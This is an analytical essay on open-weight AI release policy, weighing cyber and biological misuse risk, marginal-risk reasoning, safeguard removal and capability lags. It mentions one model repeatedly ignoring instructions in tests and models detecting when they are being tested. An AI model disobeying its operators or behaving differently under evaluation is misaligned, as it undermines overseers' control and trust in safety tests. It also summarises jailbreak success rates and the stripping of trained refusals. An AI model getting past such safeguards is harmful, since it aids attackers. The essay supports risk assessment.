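Both attackers and defenders took an interest in GLM-5.2 soon after its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get round its safeguards. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Forum discussions and a vendor's recommendation don't show which side gained more.

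Saxe thinks it is too late to deny attackers good AI, and he doesn't conclude that governments should restrict open models. He wants the best models to reach defenders and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers get to use closed models too. He also says, without giving figures, that defenders have been far faster at repairing the flaws frontier models discover than attackers have been at exploiting new ones. If he is right, slow repair may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. But he proposes wide access to closed models, which would give defenders the capability while letting providers keep logs of use. His argument therefore supports wide access but weakens the assumption that access requires published weights.

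### Tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reported Z.ai's own scores for two separate security skills. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, and ExploitBench tests how well it can exploit known flaws.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
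|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | not given | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 finds security flaws as well as the best closed models do and is much worse at exploiting them, which seems to favor defenders. But Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and its score for exploiting them also more than doubled from one version to the next, which Z.ai had not intended. Developers may therefore be unable to publish a model that is excellent at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. The model's score of 84.5% for finding flaws also does not mean that it would find that share of the unknown flaws in real software, which is the number that matters in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula.

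Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic considered able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They concluded that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building such attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but accepted that defenders can benefit too.

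Anthropic sells a rival product, so its judgement of the overall effect deserves some caution. However, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The finding about safeguards matters mainly for unskilled attackers, because skilled ones can retrain the weights to remove safeguards. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint which found that no current method of protecting open models withstands every kind of tampering.

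In a harder test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. This is probably a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a bank running an agent on its own network has much more to lose if the agent disobeys than a criminal running one on somebody else's.

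The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July was less alarming. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, but four closed models on public sale had already completed it, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench came entirely from partial progress, such as making the software crash, so GLM-5.3's 54% doesn't mean it built complete attacks in half the cases.

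Compared with closed models, Kimi K3 could give an ordinary criminal more help than the scores suggest. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3 was tested as Moonshot built it.

Nearly all of these tests measure attack, so they can't show which side gains more. A better experiment would compare two teams using the same model, one attacking a working network and the other defending it, with two teams doing the same without the model. Until someone runs such tests on several generations of models, claims that open models favour defenders or attackers are mostly informed guesses.

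### Maintained software, neglected systems and fraud

The theory still gives some guidance about which defenders would gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe's account of why defence eventually wins requires that full protection at any one point stops an attack there, and that defenders can protect every point. These conditions hold much better for some kinds of computer crime than for others.

Defenders come closest to having the advantage in software that its makers actively maintain. A browser company can search its own code with the best available model, fix what it finds and update most users quickly. An open model of the same strength would help small software projects that no closed developer has approved for access to its model. Publishing the open model may harm these projects at first and help them later, and that shift could come soon if models keep improving at the current rate.

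Neglected systems, such as the small, weakly defended networks that Kimi K3 can attack, are less likely to benefit from open models. The owner of such a network has probably not installed last year's updates and is unlikely to download a model with trillions of parameters to look for new flaws. Attackers will use the model, so each improvement in open models leaves these networks more vulnerable unless somebody else takes over their defence. Security companies might do this cheaply with open models, which is the most plausible way for small firms to benefit.

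Fraud fails the conditions more clearly. Saxe expects retrained open models to run long confidence tricks in convincing language with very little human help. A software update can't make people immune to flattery or fear. Banks can use AI to spot suspicious payments, but they don't need open models to do it, because they are large, identifiable customers who can buy a closed one. Open release therefore probably favours fraudsters, though each fraud does limited harm.

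### Biology

Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines. American regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the population took longer.

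Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions for defence to gain the advantage look hard to meet here. Vaccines reduce the harm from a disease but don't always prevent infection, and no government could protect its whole population in advance against every possible pathogen. Better AI might cut the time needed to design a vaccine from months to days, but it would do less to speed up trials, build factories or persuade people to be vaccinated. Defence might therefore never gain the advantage, even as both sides become more capable.

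The argument from access is also weaker in biology, because the people who design vaccines or watch for outbreaks work mostly for a limited number of companies, universities and public agencies, which a developer could approve one by one. No developer could vet all the defenders in cybersecurity, since almost every organisation has computers to defend.

The best reply to concerns about biological attacks is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. People learn to grow and handle dangerous organisms through long practice, and experiments fail for reasons that written instructions don't cover. Each physical step also gives the authorities a chance to intervene, for instance by requiring suppliers to check their customers. If these obstacles are large enough, even a model that provides a great deal of biological information can add little to the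 danger.

This reply is convincing for weak models but becomes less so as they improve. A model that can work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next replaces some of the experience that a novice lacks. It cannot replace the materials, but Amodei says these are widely available. The testing he proposes would probably be most useful as controlled trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help, since a written exam can't measure practical skill.

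Even if the reply is right, it shows only that attackers gain little from a release. For open models to favour defence, as the letter claims, defenders must also gain more than attackers, and in biology they could get most of that benefit through approved access.

Developers can't decide separately for each of these fields, because a general-purpose model's weights contain what it learned about all of them. Publishing a model that would make browsers safer also publishes what it learned about biological viruses, unless its developers left dangerous biology out of the training data. A model trained mainly on code could therefore be worth publishing at a level of skill where a general model would not be.

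## The argument that a release adds little risk

Releasing a model that helps attackers more than defenders could still do little harm, because attackers may already have the same help from other sources. A burglar who can find a lock-picking guide in a library gains nothing from a chatbot that repeats it. This argument for open weights has two premises. The first is that people should judge a release only by the harm it adds. The second is that existing tools already enable nearly all of the harm that the model could.

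The first premise is equally true of strong and weak models. The second was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2024, at least for biology and hacking. It becomes harder to defend as models improve, and whether it is true also depends on which existing tools they are compared with.

### Six steps for measuring added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the argument into a method for measuring marginal risk. For personalised scam emails, their six steps would go roughly like this:

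1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Small criminal groups write emails that trick particular employees into giving up passwords.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Email filters catch many of these messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, such as criminals deceiving more people when they use one.
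5. Work out how easily defenders could respond, for example with better filters.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how cheap the models will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with little skill make such pictures of a particular person and good defences were hard to find. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

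Even a weak model can add a serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues mainly found that researchers had too little evidence to say whether open models in general add much risk. They never claimed that the risk is low, and anyone who cites their paper as proof of safety is mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence that the risk is low.

Their low estimate for software flaws also depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Anyone who applies the estimate to a much stronger model has to recheck those assumptions.

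Kapoor and colleagues also warned that the method cannot settle whether to publish a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only threats that someone has already thought of. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the method doesn't favour either side.

### What the early studies tested

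The claim that open models added little to a web search came largely from biology. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to pose as attackers and question Llama 2, Meta's open model, about how to obtain a dangerous virus. A version that didn't refuse requests gave some of them nearly all the key information. But the study had no comparison group using only a search engine, and Kapoor and colleagues objected that such information was already on the public internet.

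Two experiments published in January 2024 made that comparison. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot, which RAND did not name. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

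OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that answered questions the public version would refuse, so it is a fair stand-in for an open model of the same strength. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

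An experiment with about 25 people in each group can easily miss a moderate effect, so OpenAI's result is better evidence against a large benefit from GPT-4 than against a small one. Both experiments also tested only what people could write down and included no laboratory work.

The US government took a similar view of the evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published that report in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The agency advised against restricting open weights at that time because the evidence did not show that restrictions were needed. It said the evidence did not rule out a future need either, and asked the government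 to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

The agency therefore made no promise about stronger models. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that governments still have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release, even though they recognise such restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards.

### When a model does the work itself

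Web search is a sensible comparison for a model that mostly answers questions, but a poor one for a model that carries out tasks. A search engine can find a description of a software flaw, but the user still has to write the attack. Kimi K3 can work through many steps of a network attack on its own, an ability that a beginner cannot get from web search.

Existing tools have improved too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers already have other ways to find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find. The security firm Aisle also claimed that its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. If that is right, Mythos helps an expert less than its test scores suggest.

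The marginal risk of releasing a model can differ for each kind of attacker. A government's hacking unit may gain almost nothing from a model that gives a teenager the skills of a trained professional. Supporters of release who argue that skilled people could already cause a particular harm therefore address only part of the concern, because the added risk may come mostly from unskilled people, who are far more numerous. Zhang recommends that developers describe the attackers they are considering before they test a model, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

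### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published a study of what attackers might gain from its open gpt-oss models. The study is one of the most careful attempts by a developer to measure the added risk of a release in advance. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, as well as testing the version it planned to publish. It trained one variant, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking challenges in a programming environment.

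OpenAI then compared these versions with its closed model o3 and with the leading open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high capability in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models, but would not add substantially. These results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

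On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, and the other open models did about as well, according to Zhang. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Only 19 months earlier, an experiment by RAND and another by OpenAI had found little benefit from AI in biology, though they measured something different.

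The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the open models available in August 2025. It is much weaker evidence that those models were harmless, because it measured gpt-oss against them. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Its researchers could try only the methods they had at the time, while attackers can keep trying new ones for as long as copies of the model exist.

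The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. OpenAI could monitor and block people who used o3, but not people who ran an open model on their own computers, so a slightly weaker open model could still be more useful to an attacker.

This difference in control became more important as closed models improved. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A closed developer whose tests are inconclusive can add monitoring and release the model, but an open developer has no equally reliable precaution and would have to publish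 anyway or wait.

Inconclusive tests are likely to become more common. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A developer can show that a less capable model adds little risk by pointing to its failure at the dangerous task. Once a model starts to succeed, the developer needs evidence about real attackers and real defences, which is much harder to collect.

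### GLM-5.2 against open and closed models

The assessments of GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 show how much depends on the comparison. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. These are some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
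| Exploiting browser flaws (ExploitBench) | not given | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | about 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 added almost nothing in science or software. It probably added something in hacking, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the puzzles. GLM-5.2 looks clearly weaker than the two closed models. Someone who read only these scores might conclude that publishing it added little risk by either standard.

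However, as in the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI had measured the closed models without the filters used in their public versions. When CAISI tested safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how useful they would be.

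An open model can add risk even when a closed model is more capable, because the closed model's safeguards can block attackers. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. By a rough calculation that counts each blocked attempt as zero, an attacker does better with GLM-5.2 once GPT-5.5's safeguards stop more than about 47% of attempts. The real figure would be different, because the scores include partial progress and attackers can try again after a refusal, though they risk losing their accounts.

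SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI did see some refusals from GLM-5.2, probably because many of CAISI's requests stated a harmful purpose outright. Both organisations found that the model would help with technical work an attacker needs.

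Closed models are a fair comparison only if their safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that they do. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. An attacker will use whichever available model helps most, so one strong closed model with poor safeguards reduces the marginal risk of every open model of similar strength. If its developer later fixes those safeguards, the marginal risk of the open models goes back up.

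CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Since anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals, tests of the published version become less informative as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on biology, chemistry and hacking. They found that removing safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models. A large model may therefore look about as safe as a small one as published, but be much more dangerous once an attacker removes its safeguards.

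### Choosing what to compare a release with

Suppose three developers release equally capable open-weight models, one after another. In this invented example, expected harm is 12 units a year as long as every model at that level stays behind working safeguards. The first open release raises it to 30, and each later release adds 1, perhaps because the model runs on cheaper computers or works better in another language.

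The first release adds 18 units compared with the open models already available, and the other two add 1 each. Each of the three, considered on its own, adds 18 compared with closed models that have working safeguards, so the second and third look as risky as the first. People can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the third release is dangerous.

A developer deciding whether to release a single model should usually compare it with existing open models. Keeping the third model private would prevent only 1 unit of harm, because attackers already have the other two. A government writing a rule for all three developers should compare their models with closed ones, because a rule made before the first release could prevent all 20 units. Part of the dispute over marginal risk arises because people are discussing different decisions.

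The argument is therefore strongest for developers that follow others and weakest for the first to release a model at a new level of capability. GLM-5.3 looks more like the latter case. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), so Z.ai could not fairly have defended the release by pointing to GLM-5.2.

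Closed developers also benefit from the argument. When the American government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. This was a marginal-risk argument with an open model as the baseline. Each open release makes it easier to argue that the next model, open or closed, adds no new risk.

### Twelve small steps

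Because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, a series of small additions can produce a large total. Suppose misuse causes 10 units of expected harm per year before the first release. Developers agree that a model is safe to publish if it raises expected harm by no more than 10% over the level with the models already available. If each release raises it by the full 10%, the first brings it to 11 units per year and the tenth to about 26.

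| Release | Expected harm per year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4th | 14.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 8th | 21.4 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 12th | 31.4 | 2.9 | 21.4 |

No developer has broken the rule, yet the harm has more than tripled. At one release a month, the tripling would take a year, and after two years the harm would be almost ten times its original level. The twelfth developer can truthfully say that its model added only 2.9 units, but the same model would have added 21.4 if the other developers had not released theirs. A fixed limit of 1 unit per release would slow the growth in harm but not stop it.

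Regulators face the same problem with pollution. Each factory on a river may add too little waste to matter, so regulators limit the total in the water as well as each factory's discharge. For open models, this would mean deciding how much total harm is acceptable and measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available at the end of 2024. The baseline would need occasional revision, because defences improve and some old risks disappear. But a developer that always compares its model with last month's models cannot tell when the total has become too high.

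Real releases also don't improve in equal steps. On the ExploitBench scores that Z.ai published, Kimi K3 was about 8 points ahead of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 was about 22 points ahead of Kimi K3. The second increase was nearly three times the first, though these scores don't measure harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing. Open models that follow a few months behind the frontier are likely to repeat such jumps, which makes a rule that depends on small steps even less reliable.

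### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The premise could become true again if developers published models that lacked the most dangerous abilities. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious adds little to that threat, whether compared with a search engine, a closed model or another open one. Refusal training can't achieve this, because the model still has the knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that removing it later works poorly. They therefore consider filtering the training data one of the most promising safeguards for open models.

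In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others tested filtering training data by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject, and further training on as many as 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully restore it. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It also removed many harmless documents.

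This is the best evidence that an open model can keep a safeguard after release. But the models had only roughly one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, and a determined attacker can eventually undo any such protection with enough data and further training. Even a lasting safeguard only makes misuse harder, though that can still be worthwhile because it stops attackers who lack the skill or money to retrain a large model.

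Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found filtering had not been effective in gpt-oss. They suggest that success depends on how a developer filters, but developers rarely disclose how much they removed, so results are hard to compare. The effect seems to last when filtering removes a whole scientific field. Filtering works less well for a narrow topic within a field, or for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to refuse.

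Filtering errors are also expensive. The filter must cover billions of documents in many languages, and a developer may not discover that it failed until after a long training run. The developer might then have to repeat the run or publish a model it knows is unsafe. Larger models may also need stricter filters, since they can learn from fewer examples.

Filtering is hardest for hacking, because a programmer who fixes a flaw needs much of the same knowledge as someone who exploits it. A filter that removed all of that knowledge would also make the model worse at programming and at defending against attacks, and few customers would want such a model. Casper and colleagues treat filtering such closely connected skills as an unsolved problem. For the next few years, filtering is therefore much more likely to make the premise true again in biology than in hacking.

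### What a filtered model can still learn

This safeguard may also weaken as models grow more capable. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A small model may understand little of a difficult scientific paper, but a far stronger one could read it, compare it with others and explain what to do, even if its training data had left out the subject. The stronger model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. Casper and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities from harmless data.

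Filtering a model's training data would protect best against misuse of information that is hard to find, because an attacker could supply the rest. A filtered model might give an attacker little beyond what a web search does today, but the same filter could fail on a much stronger model that needs only a few published papers to work out what was removed. Developers would have to test filtered models with the relevant papers and a search tool available, since testing them without these would make the filter look more effective than it is.

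A related approach, modular training, keeps the dangerous knowledge separate instead of discarding it. During training, the developer directs what the model learns from hazardous documents into a particular set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights before publication and keep the complete model for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

In 2025 Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried this on a model of about 250 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did with a method that suppresses the subject after training. The approach also handled mislabeled documents better than filtering did, because the model tended to store what it learned from them in the same place.

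That model was thousands of times smaller than today's leading open models, so the result shows only that the idea can work. Modular training also shares filtering's main weakness, since a user can give the published version the papers it never learned from. It may separate facts more easily than skills. Planning, troubleshooting and writing code are useful for almost every task, and a developer could not remove them without ruining the model.

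Both approaches protect the public only if every developer at a given level of capability uses them. If one company publishes an equally strong model with the dangerous knowledge intact, attackers will use that model, and the other developers' filtering will prevent very little. A careful developer's release would still add almost no risk, but the marginal-risk argument would then also apply to careless releases, because the knowledge would already be available.

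## The argument that restriction is futile

Supporters of open weights also argue that a developer gains nothing by withholding its weights, because they expect somebody to publish any capability that exists today only in closed models. This argument covers help that attackers cannot get yet, whereas the marginal-risk argument concerns help they can already get. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Lambert called it another step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", according to a news report reposted on traeai.

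The argument goes like this:

1. Once one developer has built a capability, others will build it and publish it.
2. They will do so soon.
3. No measure that a free society could accept would change this.
4. Withholding the weights therefore gains nothing.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that restriction is futile. If others will publish in six months, withholding a model still gains six months, and proponents of the argument have to show that this delay is worth nothing. The value of the delay depends on how dangerous the model is, so the strength of the argument depends on the model's capability.

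### Why a capability gets cheaper to reproduce

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the best reason to believe the first premise. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They describe training as two conversions, in which money buys computing operations and operations produce performance:

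*performance = A(H(money))*

*H* is the number of operations a sum of money buys, and *A* is the performance those operations produce. Chipmakers keep improving *H*, and researchers keep improving *A*. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the operations needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, the cost of the ImageNet model would have fallen from $1,000 to about $6 in four years, which is close to the real figure.

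Language models may follow different rates, but the little evidence that Pilz and colleagues cite is similar. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If the image-recognition rates held for a model that cost $100 million, the cost of matching it would fall like this:

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it |
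|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million |
| 2 | $8 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $170,000 |

Only a handful of companies can spend $100 million on one training run, but many organisations can spend $170,000. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also produce a performance effect, because a company that keeps spending $100 million gets a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability, including the dangerous ones, before everyone else does.

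The falling cost of training explains why a capability spreads over several years, but capabilities now spread within months. They spread this quickly because some well-funded developers publish their weights, which lets everyone else skip the cost of training. The second premise is therefore partly circular, because developers justify publishing by citing a rapid spread that publishing causes.

### Controlling a fixed capability or the frontier

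In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, where restriction can work, and controlling a fixed capability. A government that wants to control the frontier, for example to know how fast the most advanced AI is progressing, can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, means watching more people every year because the cost of that capability keeps falling.

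Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the delay at a year or less for general performance.

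Each kind of misuse requires a fixed level of capability. A criminal who wants to hack into a hospital's computers needs a model that can do it, and a better model elsewhere doesn't make that one less useful. Toner concludes that trying to prevent the spread of such capabilities indefinitely would be both ineffective and invasive.

But she also criticises supporters of openness who stop there, because showing that permanent control would fail does not remove the danger. She favours limited efforts to delay the wide availability of a capability. The futility argument is therefore strong against trying to contain what the best models could do two years ago, but much weaker against delaying the spread of something a closed model first did last month.

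### The measured lag

AISI's July 2026 study is the most careful public measurement of how far open models lag in a dangerous skill. It put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier figure of 6 to 10 months covers open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

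The upper figure, seven months, comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Also, when a model stalls halfway through an attack, the testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The comparison with 2025 also warrants caution because it relies on tests that AISI ran internally, and the new figures come from only two open models. AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

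Open models matched the April advances within months. In September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 shared that model's strength at building complete attacks. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined several hacking tests and found a somewhat longer lag.

In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that only ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the best American models on key benchmarks. But K3 did much worse on hacking than on those benchmarks. GLM-5.3's lag is at the short end of Amodei's range, so his estimate held up reasonably well.

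Broader measurements give more varied results. Epoch AI uses a general index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another general index to calculate the lag on 3 December.

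| Measurement | Skill | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
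| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative result. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public questions, which makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are. The LessWrong analysis suggests that the gap is even larger in real work. Faulty hosting might explain part of the difference between public and private benchmarks, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, whose errors can make an open model perform worse.

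### Whether the lag is shrinking

The second premise would be stronger if the lag were shrinking towards zero. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era has fallen by about half with each new era. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents. The LessWrong analysis finds instead that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

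Both can be right because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to match the model that opens each era. By the time an open model matches it, closed developers have usually moved further ahead. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

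In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), an engineer at an AI hosting company, drew a straight line through the lags of open models behind closed ones on a popular index. The line, drawn in June 2026, reached zero on 3 December, but Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a different index from the same publisher.

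By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would match closed ones in about 11 months. But Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

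All these measurements give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. A policymaker wants to know when an open model will match today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that yet. The measurements also start from a closed model's release, although the capability exists earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Developers of open models also hold them back for testing, but probably for less time.

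### What a delay is worth

The missing premise, that a short delay is worthless, can be checked with a simple formula:

*value of delay = months gained × (harm avoided per month − benefit lost per month)*

Suppose an open model would give people 3 units of benefit a month, and withholding it for six months would delay both the benefit and the harm. If the model would cause 1 unit of harm a month, the delay is worth 6 × (1 − 3) = −12, so the developer should publish. If it would cause 10 units a month, the delay is worth 6 × (10 − 3) = +42, so the developer should wait.

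| Months gained | Harm of 1 a month | Harm of 10 a month | Harm of 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −12 | +42 | +582 |
| 1 | −2 | +7 | +97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

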